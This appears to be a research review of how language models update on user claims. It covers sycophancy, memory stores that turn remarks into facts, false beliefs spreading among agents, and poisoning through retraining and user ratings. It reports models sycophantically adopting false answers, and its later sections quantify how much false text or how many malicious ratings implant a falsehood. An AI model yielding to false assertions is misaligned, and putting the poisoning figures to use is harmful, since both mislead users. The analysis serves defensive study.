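In Llama, pruning reduced useful correction more than it reduced sycophancy. Movement towards right answers from reliable sources fell by 53%, while movement towards users' wrong answers fell by 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where useful correction fell by 25% and sycophancy by 42%.

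Some of the updating that pruning removed was probably excessive. If a source is right 90% of the time and its errors fall evenly across the other options, its answer to a four-option question has a likelihood ratio of 27 and should add 3.3 to the log-odds. Before pruning, Llama moved by nearly twice that amount for reliable sources, and Qwen by more than seven times. After pruning, Llama's response to reliable sources was about right by this measure, but its response to a user's bare assertion was also about 3.3, which is still far too much.

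Pruning shows that both behaviours depend on the same weights, but it doesn't show that those weights assess evidence. In most of these tests, the prompt names an option and the model moves towards it. The shared weights might only make a named option more likely, with any judgement about the speaker happening elsewhere. Some prompts help to test this because the user or source only doubted the model's answer and named no alternative. Pruning reduced the effect of a user's doubt about a right answer by 39% in Qwen, nearly as much as it reduced the effect of a wrong suggestion. In Llama the reduction was only 11%, although half of the examples used to choose the weights were doubts. Qwen's result fits a general mechanism for revising answers, while Llama's looks more like a mechanism for promoting whatever option the prompt names.

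The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected this way, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama were also selected for sycophancy. The overlap with weights selected for recalling facts was only about 1%, so the overlap with sycophancy isn't a coincidence. But when the team reran the sycophancy selection on fresh examples, 70% of the weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama were selected again. The overlap between reliable sources and sycophancy was therefore less than half of what identical mechanisms would produce, so part of the sycophancy mechanism may respond only to users.

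Even a completely shared mechanism wouldn't rule out approval as the original cause. Preference tuning might reward agreement with users and thereby strengthen a general tendency to accept claims. Approval would then explain why the model gives assertions too much weight, even though it does so through in-context updating. Shapira and colleagues studied only finished models, but researchers could test this explanation by comparing one model before and after preference tuning to see whether its trust rose only for users or for every source.

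Approval may also better explain other kinds of flattery. Pruning didn't consistently reduce overly positive feedback on users' work or excessive validation of their opinions. In Llama, the average rate of positive feedback on maths, arguments and poems was 49.4% before pruning and 49.9% after. Fixing factual sycophancy may therefore leave those problems unchanged.

### How much of its own view a model keeps

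Bayes' rule simply adds new evidence to the initial log-odds. Kawada and Kellis propose a more general formula for what models do, which they call the evidence-integration law:

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the evidence.

The log-odds here are those of the suggested answer relative to the right one. The prior weight, w, is the share of the model's initial view that it keeps. A Bayesian's prior weight is 1, because getting new evidence doesn't justify giving old evidence less weight.

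To measure w, Kawada and Kellis recorded the probability a model gave each of several wrong answers before it saw any suggestion. They then suggested the answers one at a time and measured how strongly the final log-odds depended on the initial ones. Across nine open-weight models doing multi-step arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model discarded a substantial part of what it had already worked out.

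In their example, 4 × 28 + 15, the correct answer is 127. Suppose a model's initial log-odds for 137 over 127 are −4, which gives 137 a probability of about 2% if those are the only two options. A user then says the answer is 137, and this assertion adds 3 to the log-odds, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 20. A Bayesian's log-odds become −4 + 3 = −1, or a probability of 27%, so it keeps the right answer. A model with a prior weight of 0.4 ends up at 0.4 × (−4) + 3 = 1.4, or 80%, so it switches to 137.

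The weight matters most for claims that the model had the best reason to reject, as the same calculation shows for other starting points.

| Initial probability of the claim | Afterwards, with w = 1 | Afterwards, with w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 50,000 | 7% |
| 2% | 27% | 80% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 88% | 99.3% | 98% |

With a weight of 0.4, a one-in-a-million claim rises to about 1 in 250 even if the push is zero. Measured pushes were also much larger than 3, ranging from 7 to 36, and even 7 is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1,100. Models therefore give too little weight to their own knowledge and too much to the suggestion.

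The weight a model gives its initial answer also depends on whether a suggestion comes from a user or a tool. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 for users and from 0.00 to 0.44 for tools, and was lower for tools in all nine models. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, kept 60% of its initial log-odds after a user's suggestion and none after a tool's. This supports Shapira and colleagues, since a model that mainly sought approval should give way more readily to a user than to a tool.

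Arithmetic is a convenient test because the right answer is certain, but the Canberra example involves remembering a fact rather than calculating. Kawada and Kellis found weights between 0.13 and 0.69 in other subjects, including word problems, logic and physics, so low weights aren't limited to arithmetic. We still don't know how much a model keeps of a fact it has read thousands of times.

Models were also most easily persuaded of mistakes they were already inclined to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time when someone suggested it, but comparable wrong answers only 6.4% of the time. This makes popular misconceptions a particular risk. The model may have partly learned from its training text the same mistake people make when they guess that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and thousands of users will suggest Sydney rather than a random city.

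### Adopting an answer the model can reject

Both explanations assume that the model has the correct information, so it matters whether that information affects its answers. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles in which the model must set each variable in a list to true or false so that every rule holds. Solving such a puzzle is hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the rules one by one.

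The researchers gave twelve models invalid puzzle solutions in two tasks. In one, the model judged whether the solution was valid and could write out its working. Eleven models rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. In the other task, a user or tool offered the same solution and the model had to solve the puzzle. The models then adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid solution, although it had rejected them all in the checking task.

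Models can't be giving in only because they overrate the user, since a model that weighed all its evidence would include the result of its own check. The models may never have run the check. In related tests on physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve models used a median of 33 or fewer of the 4,096 tokens allowed for working. Gemma-4-31B used more, and it gave in less when it wrote more. On circuits and gene sequences, it adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to answer immediately. When it could work first, it adopted them 45% of the time in the third of its answers with the least working and 21% in the third with the most.

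Another possible reason is that the models couldn't produce a correct answer themselves. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the logic puzzles unaided, so if it had rejected the suggested solution, it would probably have returned another invalid one. This explanation doesn't apply to Australia's capital, which any of these models could name.

An assistant might correctly say that Sydney isn't Australia's capital when a user asks, yet accept the false claim when the user mentions it in passing while planning a trip. A test in which the model only judges claims would miss this failure.

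### When one user keeps arguing

If the evidence-integration law applies afresh to each message, a user can make the model discount its original view further by sending more messages. With a prior weight of 0.4 and a push of 3, a one-in-a-million claim rises to 7% after one message and 88% after two. A Bayesian who mistakenly treated the two messages as independent would still put it at about 1 in 2,500. After many messages, the model's original view would hardly affect its final one.

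Kawada and Kellis tested only pairs of messages, and the results broadly fit the prediction. Each new message acted on the view the previous one produced, and later messages counted for more than earlier ones. A second message that agreed with the first had less effect, as the law predicts. Most models discount exact repeats, so the calculation above applies, at most, to a user who keeps making the point in new ways.

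Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested models in longer arguments. They used 1,236 yes/no questions on general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, and had GPT-4o write up to four persuasive messages in favour of the wrong answer. A model may reject an argument in its reply when its answer to the question has already changed, so after each message they asked the question again in a separate prompt that allowed only "yes" or "no". They took the answer from the probabilities of the first word, and left this check out of the conversation so that it couldn't affect the next turn.

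By the fourth message, GPT-4o-mini had changed from right to wrong on 16% of the general-knowledge questions and 57% of the medical ones. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest of the six models, had done so on more than 95% of each set, and 82.5% of its changes came immediately after the first message. Larger models weren't always more resistant. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave in more often on average than the 7-billion-parameter version. Asking the models to state their confidence with each answer made the problem worse in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject.

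The separate check rules out mere politeness in the reply, but the persuasive messages were still in the context window, so it doesn't show that the model would give the wrong answer in a fresh chat. The messages also combined repetition with arguments, emotional appeals and invented statistics. Some of the change in the models' answers may therefore be a response to apparent evidence, and the averages don't show the effect of repetition alone. All six models are small or old by current standards.

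Geng and colleagues measured a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of debate on moral and safety questions, but this debate was even less like a user repeating a falsehood. GPT-5's opponent was another model, and the team chose the safety questions because models disagreed on them. The shift rose to 72.7% when the other model argued one side using factual information. Stated beliefs moved mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing in later ones. Someone who checked only what the model said would conclude too early that it had stopped changing.

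Long conversations seem to be risky mainly when someone is arguing in them, and the amount of text alone seems to matter less. GPT-5 shifted on 13.5% of political questions after reading long texts on political subjects, and on 1.7% after researching a topic for itself. The comparison is rough because the questions were different.

University of Arizona News' *Study* describes a test closer to the case of a persistent user, in which a university team repeated false statements to seven models during long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. The models date from 2022 (GPT-3.5) to early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1), so the ranking is weak evidence about current assistants. A separate ranking of how easily the models were persuaded is doubtful even for its time. DeepSeek ranked as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it tended to give sarcastic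 answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret.

Two of the Arizona findings may also hold for later models. One is that some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again in the same conversation. Neither seeking the user's approval nor giving too much weight to the user's claims as evidence easily explains this, since the user pushed in the same direction throughout. It looks more like the instability that Hu and Qu saw when models abandoned right answers after reading lines that agreed with those answers. A tester who asks only once, at the end, could find such a model either accepting or rejecting the statement.

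All seven models were also more susceptible on obscure topics, which their training data presumably covered less. The evidence-integration law predicts this, because a model with weak initial log-odds needs less pressure to change its belief. Some of that openness is justified, since a user who brings up an obscure subject often has more information about it than the model does.

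## Assertions kept in memory or shared between users

A user who convinces an assistant of a false claim usually affects only that conversation. If the assistant saves the claim to memory, it can come back months later in a chat where nobody has mentioned it, or in someone else's chat if several people share the memory store.

### How a remark becomes a stored fact

Most memory systems work in four steps. First, a language model reads a conversation and writes short notes about it. The system then merges notes that overlap. When the user asks something new, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant, though some assistants use all of them. Finally, it places the notes in the context window, where the model reads them along with the question.

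A claim can lose part of its history each time it is stored or shared. Suppose a user planning a trip says in March that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the assistant corrects them.

| Stage | What the text might be | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user says Sydney is the capital, and the assistant replies that it is Canberra | Nothing |
| Note | The user says Sydney is the capital of Australia | The correction |
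| Compressed note | Sydney is the capital of Australia | The speaker and the date |

If the user asks in September which city the embassies are in, the model may receive only the last line and be unable to tell that it began as one person's mistake. Leaving out who made the claim may also make it more persuasive, since Shapira and colleagues found that models trust a lookup tool more than a user, and a list of stored facts looks more like a tool's output.

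Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that even an authorised summariser can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. Attackers can also plant false memories deliberately, and one such entry can affect any number of later sessions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memory stores of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and found that 86–100% of the stored suggestions the user had never accepted appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. Hermes also kept outdated values in 27–47% of cases after the user had revised them.

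Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested how such notes affect later answers. They gave 16 models a five-turn chat in which the user made a claim, mostly about a preference or a social question. They then deleted everything except the notes the agent had chosen to write, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had.

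The gap between 68.1% and 35.6% may overstate the effect of the notes, because agents probably save the claims they already find convincing. But when the team firmly told one model not to save the claim, its failure rate fell to that of runs with no saved note, so the notes do seem to matter. Newer models did much better overall. With Hermes, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol.

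### Memory compared with the original conversation

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a benchmark called MIST to test whether memory makes sycophancy worse than the conversation alone would. A simulated user defends a misconception while the assistant politely corrects them. A model then receives either the full conversation or a commercial memory system's notes on it, and answers a question on which the misconception points to a wrong option. The score is the share of questions the model got right with no context but now answers with the user's wrong option.

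The questions covered science and medicine, where there is a factual answer, and moral dilemmas on which most people agree. The table compares the full conversation with notes from Mem0, the memory system that usually had the largest effect.

| Model | Science, full chat | Science, Mem0 | Moral, full chat | Moral, Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 40.2% |
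| Qwen 3.5 | 3.5% | 14.4% | 6.4% | 55.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 16.2% | 69.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 46.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as "up to 40%", which is too low whether it means a relative change or percentage points. Sonnet's rate on moral questions rose by 38.6 points, to 25 times its original level. Kimi's rose by 53.6 points, the largest increase in the table. For a fact such as Australia's capital, the science results are a better guide, and those rates rose by 0.7 to 10.9 points with Mem0. The moral results may be higher partly because a note about someone's values looks like a preference the assistant should respect.

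Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to extraction, the step that turns a conversation into notes. To test this, they replaced the notes with the original chat text and, separately, replaced the prompt that presents memories with a minimal one. Making both changes lowered sycophancy on moral questions from 31.2% to 12.6%. Replacing the notes accounted for 10 to 15 points of the 18.6-point drop, depending on which change came first, and replacing the prompt accounted for the rest.

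The notes did harm mainly because of what they left out. When the team replaced them with summaries of various lengths, shorter summaries were no worse than longer ones, and all were better than the notes. Mem0 seems to have dropped the assistant's side of the conversation. Its sycophancy rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the assistant had agreed with the user and 42.1% when it had firmly disagreed, but only 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. With Zep, which also records what the assistant said, firm disagreement lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

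The team tried three remedies on Mem0 with GPT-5.2. One added a warning that memories might be opinions or misconceptions. Another made Mem0 extract notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced the notes with a summary that recorded who had said what.

| | Mem0 | With a warning | With the assistant's messages | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, science | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
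| Sycophancy, moral | 41.0% | 26.5% | 20.3% | 12.8% |
| Accuracy on a separate memory test | 73.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and didn't make the system worse at remembering, but it had no way to reconcile new information with old summaries, so contradictions would build up. Including the assistant's messages also caused errors, because the team relabelled them as the user's and the notes often recorded the misconception and its correction as one person's confused opinion. Even so, including them halved sycophancy on moral questions, which suggests that keeping the correction helps even when it is attributed to the wrong speaker.

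### Two more benchmarks

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, found a larger effect on factual questions. In a preliminary test, they put a user's mistaken memory, such as recalling from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, directly before a question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sycophancy rate rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. The test used only the text of a memory, with no memory system, so it measured only the last of the four steps.

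The same model's rate on factual questions rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7% with seven real memory systems. Giving it the full past dialogue instead raised the rate to 32.7%, about as much as the best memory systems did. In MIST, by contrast, the full conversation did little harm. One likely reason is that the MIST conversations contained an explicit correction, which the full text preserved.

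Better retrieval wouldn't solve the problem, because in three of the systems, tested with the small model Qwen3-8B, 61–62% of errors came after the system had found the relevant memory. A warning to use memories only when appropriate helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but it made personalised answers worse in every setting. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average performance in all four setups.

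*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming figure, a median sycophancy failure rate of 97.8% across 18 models. This is an absolute rate, so it doesn't measure how much memory increased sycophancy. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three answers was sycophantic. A model that gave a sycophantic answer 72% of the time, independently on each try, would reach 97.8% by that rule. The figure shows that such failures are easy to find, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet them.

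PersistBench is more useful for showing the downside of a fix, because it also includes questions that a model can answer well only by using its memories. The team tried retrieving only the memories most similar to the question. With a strict threshold, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, mostly because the model received fewer memories, but the failure rate on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%.

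### Deleting one copy of a repeated claim

In a shared store or channel, the same claim can appear many times. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) studied this in a simulation where AI agents scheduled meetings through shared message boards. Some agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. Chidichimo took 220 cases in which another agent had accepted the claim, removed some of the messages and asked that agent again whether the participant was away.

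| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most important message | 50% |
| Random messages, as many as in the redundant set | 41% |
| The redundant set | 2% |

Removing even the most important message, measured by how much support for the false answer fell without it, made little difference because the others made the same claim. In 188 of the 220 cases, any of several messages could sustain the false answer alone, so none was necessary. The method removed about 8 of 17 messages on average. If exactly 8 made the claim, removing 8 at random would catch them all only about once in 24,000 tries.

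An ideal reasoner would also barely react to losing one copy, because eight copies that depend on the same source give little more evidence than one. So if a claim survives a single deletion, that doesn't show that the model counts copies as separate evidence. It does mean that whoever corrects a shared store has to find every entry that rests on the claim, including summaries written from it. Lin and colleagues describe a similar result for agents that learn reusable procedures from their own past work. Removing the harmful procedures recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more.

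The agents in the scheduling experiment had no trained knowledge about the participant's travel, so they were less equipped to reject the claim than a model is to reject a false one about Canberra. The method also finds the messages that support an answer whether or not the answer is right, so someone still has to know which claim is false. In a social deduction game, the same kind of removal cut correct votes against an impostor from 92% to 54%.

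### False memories in a group of agents

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had both private memories and a shared source. They put six agents in a network and had one of them, the fabricator, promote a false claim about something invented. In each of ten rounds, every agent searched a simulated web, exchanged messages with its neighbours and updated its memory. The fabricator published articles supporting the claim, as did any agent that came to accept it.

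When asked directly, the ten models accepted at most 9.1% of the 540 claims. After ten rounds in the network, the share of honest agents that accepted a claim ranged from 33.7% for Claude Opus 5 in one network layout to 96.0% for Qwen3-32B in another. Acceptance rose with size among the three smaller Qwen models, so larger models weren't reliably safer.

In tests with two small models, the team then removed the fabricator after five rounds but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance was within 0.8 points of its earlier level at every degree of plausibility. By then an agent could find several articles and neighbours that agreed, though all of them traced back to one source. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents never published, so republishing wasn't essential.

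Yu and colleagues compared four remedies using Qwen3-8B.

| Remedy | Honest agents that accepted the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labelling the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Articles refuting the claim, added after the fabricator left | 57.1% |
| A correction sent to every agent, after the fabricator left | 27.8% |

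The general reminder helped only slightly, whereas the warning in MIST cut sycophancy on moral questions by about a third. The labels probably failed because the official pages never mentioned the invented subject and so could not contradict the claim. A direct correction may have worked better than articles because each search returned only three results, which might not include a refutation. These conditions were hard for the agents, since the only information about the subject came from the fabricator and those it had persuaded. A false claim about Australia's capital, by contrast, would contradict what the agents learned in training and many accurate web pages.

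### Rules for writing to memory

One rule is to store a claim as an attributed statement. The note would read "On 3 March the user said that Sydney is the capital, and the assistant disagreed" instead of "Sydney is the capital". The summaries in MIST are the closest test of this rule. They cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, but they also differed from the original notes in other ways. Attribution helps only if the model reading the note uses it, and the small judge models that Metales and colleagues tested ignored notes about where reports came from. Repairing a bad note later achieves less. When Mao and colleagues edited the stored notes, failures fell from 36.3% to 30.3% in one agent program and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other, which was still better than correcting the agent in conversation.

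Another rule is to record where each entry came from and when it expires. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial store that records who wrote each entry, when, and which earlier entries it came from. In the paper's test, the store correctly traced all 50 multi-step chains of entries. Such a record would let someone who corrects the "Sydney" entry find the summaries that depend on it. An entry about who is president should expire sooner than one about a country's capital.

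Dates alone don't ensure that a model uses the latest information. Xiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53% of the time when Mem0 retrieved only a user's updated preference, but 26% of the time when it also retrieved the old one. The store therefore has to mark old entries as replaced or leave them out.

But always preferring the newest entry would favour Sydney if someone added it after Canberra. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a Microsoft system that ranks memories by the average of a relevance score and a recency score. Among the memories being ranked, the newest gets a recency score of 1 and the oldest gets 0, however close together they are in time. If the store had only those two entries, each with a relevance of 0.9, Sydney would score 0.95 and Canberra 0.45. Favouring the newer entry is useful when a president changes, but not for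 a fact as stable as a country's capital.

Duplicate filters can also block corrections. Margalit and colleagues found that their store sometimes rejected a contradictory entry as a near-duplicate before checking it for contradictions. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" differs from "The capital of Australia is Sydney" by one word, so a similarity filter could easily discard the correction.

A store should also separate personal facts from facts about the world. A user is usually the best source on their own diet or travel plans, and an assistant needs those facts to be useful. But a user's word about Australia's capital adds almost no new information, so the store could leave it out or keep it only as something the user believes. AIM instead separates private memories from public ones that every user can access, and it classified 96% of test cases correctly. That protects privacy, but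 a false claim about the world can still become a public memory. Only the person who wrote a public entry can change it, so other users can't vandalise a correct entry or fix a wrong one.

### Requiring several users to agree

The last rule is to share an entry only after several users have endorsed it. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose a detailed version in *PerMIT*. Each approval applies only to the exact text, and each account counts once. After a set number of approvals, such as ten, other users' assistants can rely on the entry without asking for confirmation. If someone objects, the next 31 eligible users who need the entry act as a panel, and 20 approvals clear it.

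Suppose that an entry needs N approvals, an attacker controls f accounts, and each honest reviewer has a probability q of catching the falsehood. The chance that it collects its approvals without any objection is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f).

With N set to ten, some invented cases give these results:

| Chance that a reviewer catches it | Coordinated accounts | Upper limit on the chance of approval without objection |
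|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 90% | 8 | 1% |
| 90% | 10 | 100% |
| 30% | 0 | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0 | 35% |

The rule works against coordinated accounts as long as the attacker has fewer accounts than the threshold, so its strength depends on how hard it is to open an account. Raising the threshold forces an attacker to open more accounts. In one of the team's calculations, raising it from three approvals to 14 cut the upper limit on risk by a factor of 58 and required less than one extra approval per user.

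The rule does much worse against shared misconceptions, which can arise without an attacker. The 2.8% in the table covers only the case in which nobody objects. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching the mistake, somebody will probably object. The panel would then clear the entry about 81% of the time, because on average nearly 22 of its 31 members would approve it. Requiring more approvals wouldn't change the 81% figure, since the panel's size and threshold would stay the same.

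Jiang and colleagues designed the system mainly to stop harmful text from websites and other outside sources. It treats whatever a user types as trusted, which the team notes means authorised, not true. A sincere user's mistake about Sydney therefore enters that user's memory unchecked. In simulations, the risk of approving a false entry rose when reviewers tended to make the same errors. The team recommends drawing reviewers from different models and groups of users. This should help with errors specific to one model or group, but less with a mistake as widespread as the one about Sydney.

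## When users' assertions enter training

A false claim in a model's weights reaches everyone who uses the model and can't be deleted like a saved note, whereas a false memory misleads only one person or workspace. Users' claims can enter the weights through their chats, their ratings of the model's replies, and their posts on public websites.

### What each kind of training rewards

Continual pre-training scores each of the model's next-word predictions with a number called the loss, which training tries to lower:

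−log P(next word, given the text so far).

Suppose a share s of the passages about Australia's capital name Sydney and the rest name Canberra. If nothing else in the passages distinguishes the two kinds, the average loss is lowest when the model gives Sydney a probability of s. The loss doesn't account for whether a passage is true or where it came from. If 900 people copy one post that names Sydney, and 100 people look up the answer separately and name Canberra, the loss is lowest when the model gives Sydney a probability of 90%, even though one source supports Sydney and a hundred support Canberra.

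Developers who train on chats often calculate the loss only on the assistant's replies, which Slocum and colleagues describe as standard practice. The model then doesn't learn to produce the user's claim, and a reply that corrects the claim teaches it the correct answer. It learns the false claim mainly from replies that agree with it, so an assistant that gives in to its users produces false training text for its successor. Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented chats in which the assistant stated a falsehood. The models adopted the falsehood less when the loss left out the user's side than when it covered both sides.

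Preference tuning on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings makes liked replies more probable and disliked ones less probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Each rating records only whether a user liked the reply. A user who thinks Australia's capital is Sydney may give "Canberra" a thumbs down, which has the same effect as a thumbs down for a real mistake. If a thousand users do this because they all read the same post, training counts the post's error a thousand times.

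Public posts go through the same next-word training as chats, so the same arithmetic applies, but with posts the developer chooses which pages to include. *Layer of Truth* points out that existing filters target spam and toxic text and aren't designed to catch a plausible sentence that contradicts an established fact. A developer can also remove copies before training, as Metales and colleagues did with news articles.

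### Retraining on false text

*Layer of Truth* is the most direct test of how repeated falsehoods affect a model during continual pre-training. The team paired each fact with a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France, and wrote both versions into many short texts in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 of these facts, varying the share of texts that gave the wrong answer.

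| Share of training texts with the wrong answer | Wrong answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, over 55% of answers flip when 50–100% of the texts are false, but at 50% the figure was only about half that. The share of ambiguous answers usually stayed between 25% and 35%, however much of the text was false, so the models mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones rather than ambiguous ones. Among the unambiguous answers, about 7–14% were wrong when 10% of the texts were false, and 36–51% when half were. These rates are close to what you would expect if the models simply matched the frequencies in their training text.

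Models often kept preferring the right answers for a long stretch of training, then switched within a few checkpoints. When all the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps of four texts each, or roughly 77 texts per fact if the texts were split evenly among the facts. A developer who tested the model only early in training could therefore see nothing wrong.

The team measured which answer the activations favored at each layer to find where the change happened. In the 3-billion-weight model, the preference for wrong answers appeared mainly from layer 25 of 36 onwards. After training on purely false text, the last layer favored the wrong answer by an average of 7.3 in log-odds, or about 1,500 to 1. After training on text that was 10% false, the late layers still favored the right answer by 3 to 4 in log-odds.

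Patching, which copies activations from the original model into the retrained one as it answers, partly reversed the flips. Patching a single layer restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked less well the more strongly the retrained model favored the wrong one. Because the copied activations came from a model that still produced the right answer, a successful patch shows that the retrained model's remaining layers can still produce it too. It doesn't show whether the retrained model's own weights still store the fact.

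All the training texts were in English, but the models also gave fewer correct answers in Russian. Their Russian answers were more often ambiguous than the falsehood itself, so the weakening of the old fact carried over to Russian more than the new falsehood did.

The abstract also says that overall performance didn't degrade, but the results only partly support this. Scores on TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, hardly changed, but scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply in every condition. After more than 1,000 steps, the models' explanations of their wrong answers often broke down into loops or fragments. Commonsense reasoning scores fell much less in a comparison run without false text. A developer would probably notice this much damage, but might not guess that false facts caused it.

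### How much false text it would take

Unlike in a real retraining run, the models in this experiment trained only on texts about the chosen facts. Suppose a developer's new data contains 100,000 passages that correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital. Users would have to add about 11,000 passages naming Sydney to make 10% of the total false, and 900,000 to make 90% false. Shares above 50% are therefore very unlikely for a fact as common as a country's capital. The model also starts with everything it learned about Canberra in its original training.

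Such high proportions of false text are much easier to reach for an obscure fact. If only two accurate passages mention the founding date of a village, 18 false posts make up 90% of the text about it. In the experiment, the preference for wrong answers was stronger for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones, but every fact had the same share of false text. Outside the laboratory, common facts have far more accurate text to counter false claims.

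Slocum and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on invented documents about one false fact at a time, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model usually began to accept the fact after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Less plausible facts took more documents. Ordinary web pages rarely discuss the chosen fact, so here too nearly all the text on the subject was false.

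### How deep a trained falsehood goes

When challenged, the models in that study mostly kept the falsehoods they had been trained on. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens about whether its knowledge was reliable, and found almost no relationship between the length of the reasoning and whether the model kept the false belief. Models sometimes brought up the true fact while reasoning and then rejected it.

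How deeply a model absorbs a falsehood depends heavily on how plausible the falsehood is. The probability the model gave each false answer before training predicted about 60% of the variation on most tests of whether the training worked. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted much less. In a smaller model, the team also searched for any consistent difference between the activations for implanted falsehoods and those for true statements. This method distinguished most of the falsehoods from true statements but missed the most plausible ones, which were about recent events.

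The claim that Australia's capital is Sydney contradicts basic knowledge, so it should be fairly hard to implant in a large model. But it should be easier to implant than the claim that the capital is Darwin, because that mistake is much less common.

The model accepted the false fact about as readily whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. It accepted the fact more readily when the documents stated it clearly and agreed with one another. Varying the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions, but made it much more likely to use the fact in indirect reasoning. Thousands of users who make the same mistake in their own words, while asking about travel, embassies or school projects, would supply that variety.

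Training a model on a false fact can also weaken unrelated abilities. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones. The models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the loss.

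### What ratings can implant

Ratings look like a safer way to learn from users, because a user can only rate what the model has written. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could still use ratings to implant a fact. Their simulated user could choose what to ask and which replies to like, but couldn't write the replies or edit the training data. The main tests used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated replies, 10% of them rated by this user.

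The false claims were about invented things, such as an animal that doesn't exist. Before training, the model chose the false claim over the truth in 5% of two-way questions. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the user had asked for the replies. Random guessing would give 50%, so 51% means that the model no longer favored the truth, and only the 65% suggests that it favored the falsehood. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%.

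For comparison, the team put false replies with good ratings directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-way questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended ones. These rates are an upper limit on what this kind of tuning can implant, rather than an estimate of what a user can achieve.

The user's ratings had much less effect on open-ended questions, which are closer to normal use. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them the user's, the model went back to its original answers about invented things and news. It took 10,000 ratings, half of them the user's, to get false content into 16% of answers. The effect was much weaker under a second tuning method, at 11% for two-way choices and 5% for open-ended answers, although the team calls the effect comparable. The study is good evidence that ratings can change more than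 a model's tone, but only weak evidence that one user could make a current assistant volunteer a false fact.

Its most worrying result is that, in the test using false financial headlines, the effect depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings and hardly on the number of honest ones. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before any malicious ratings.

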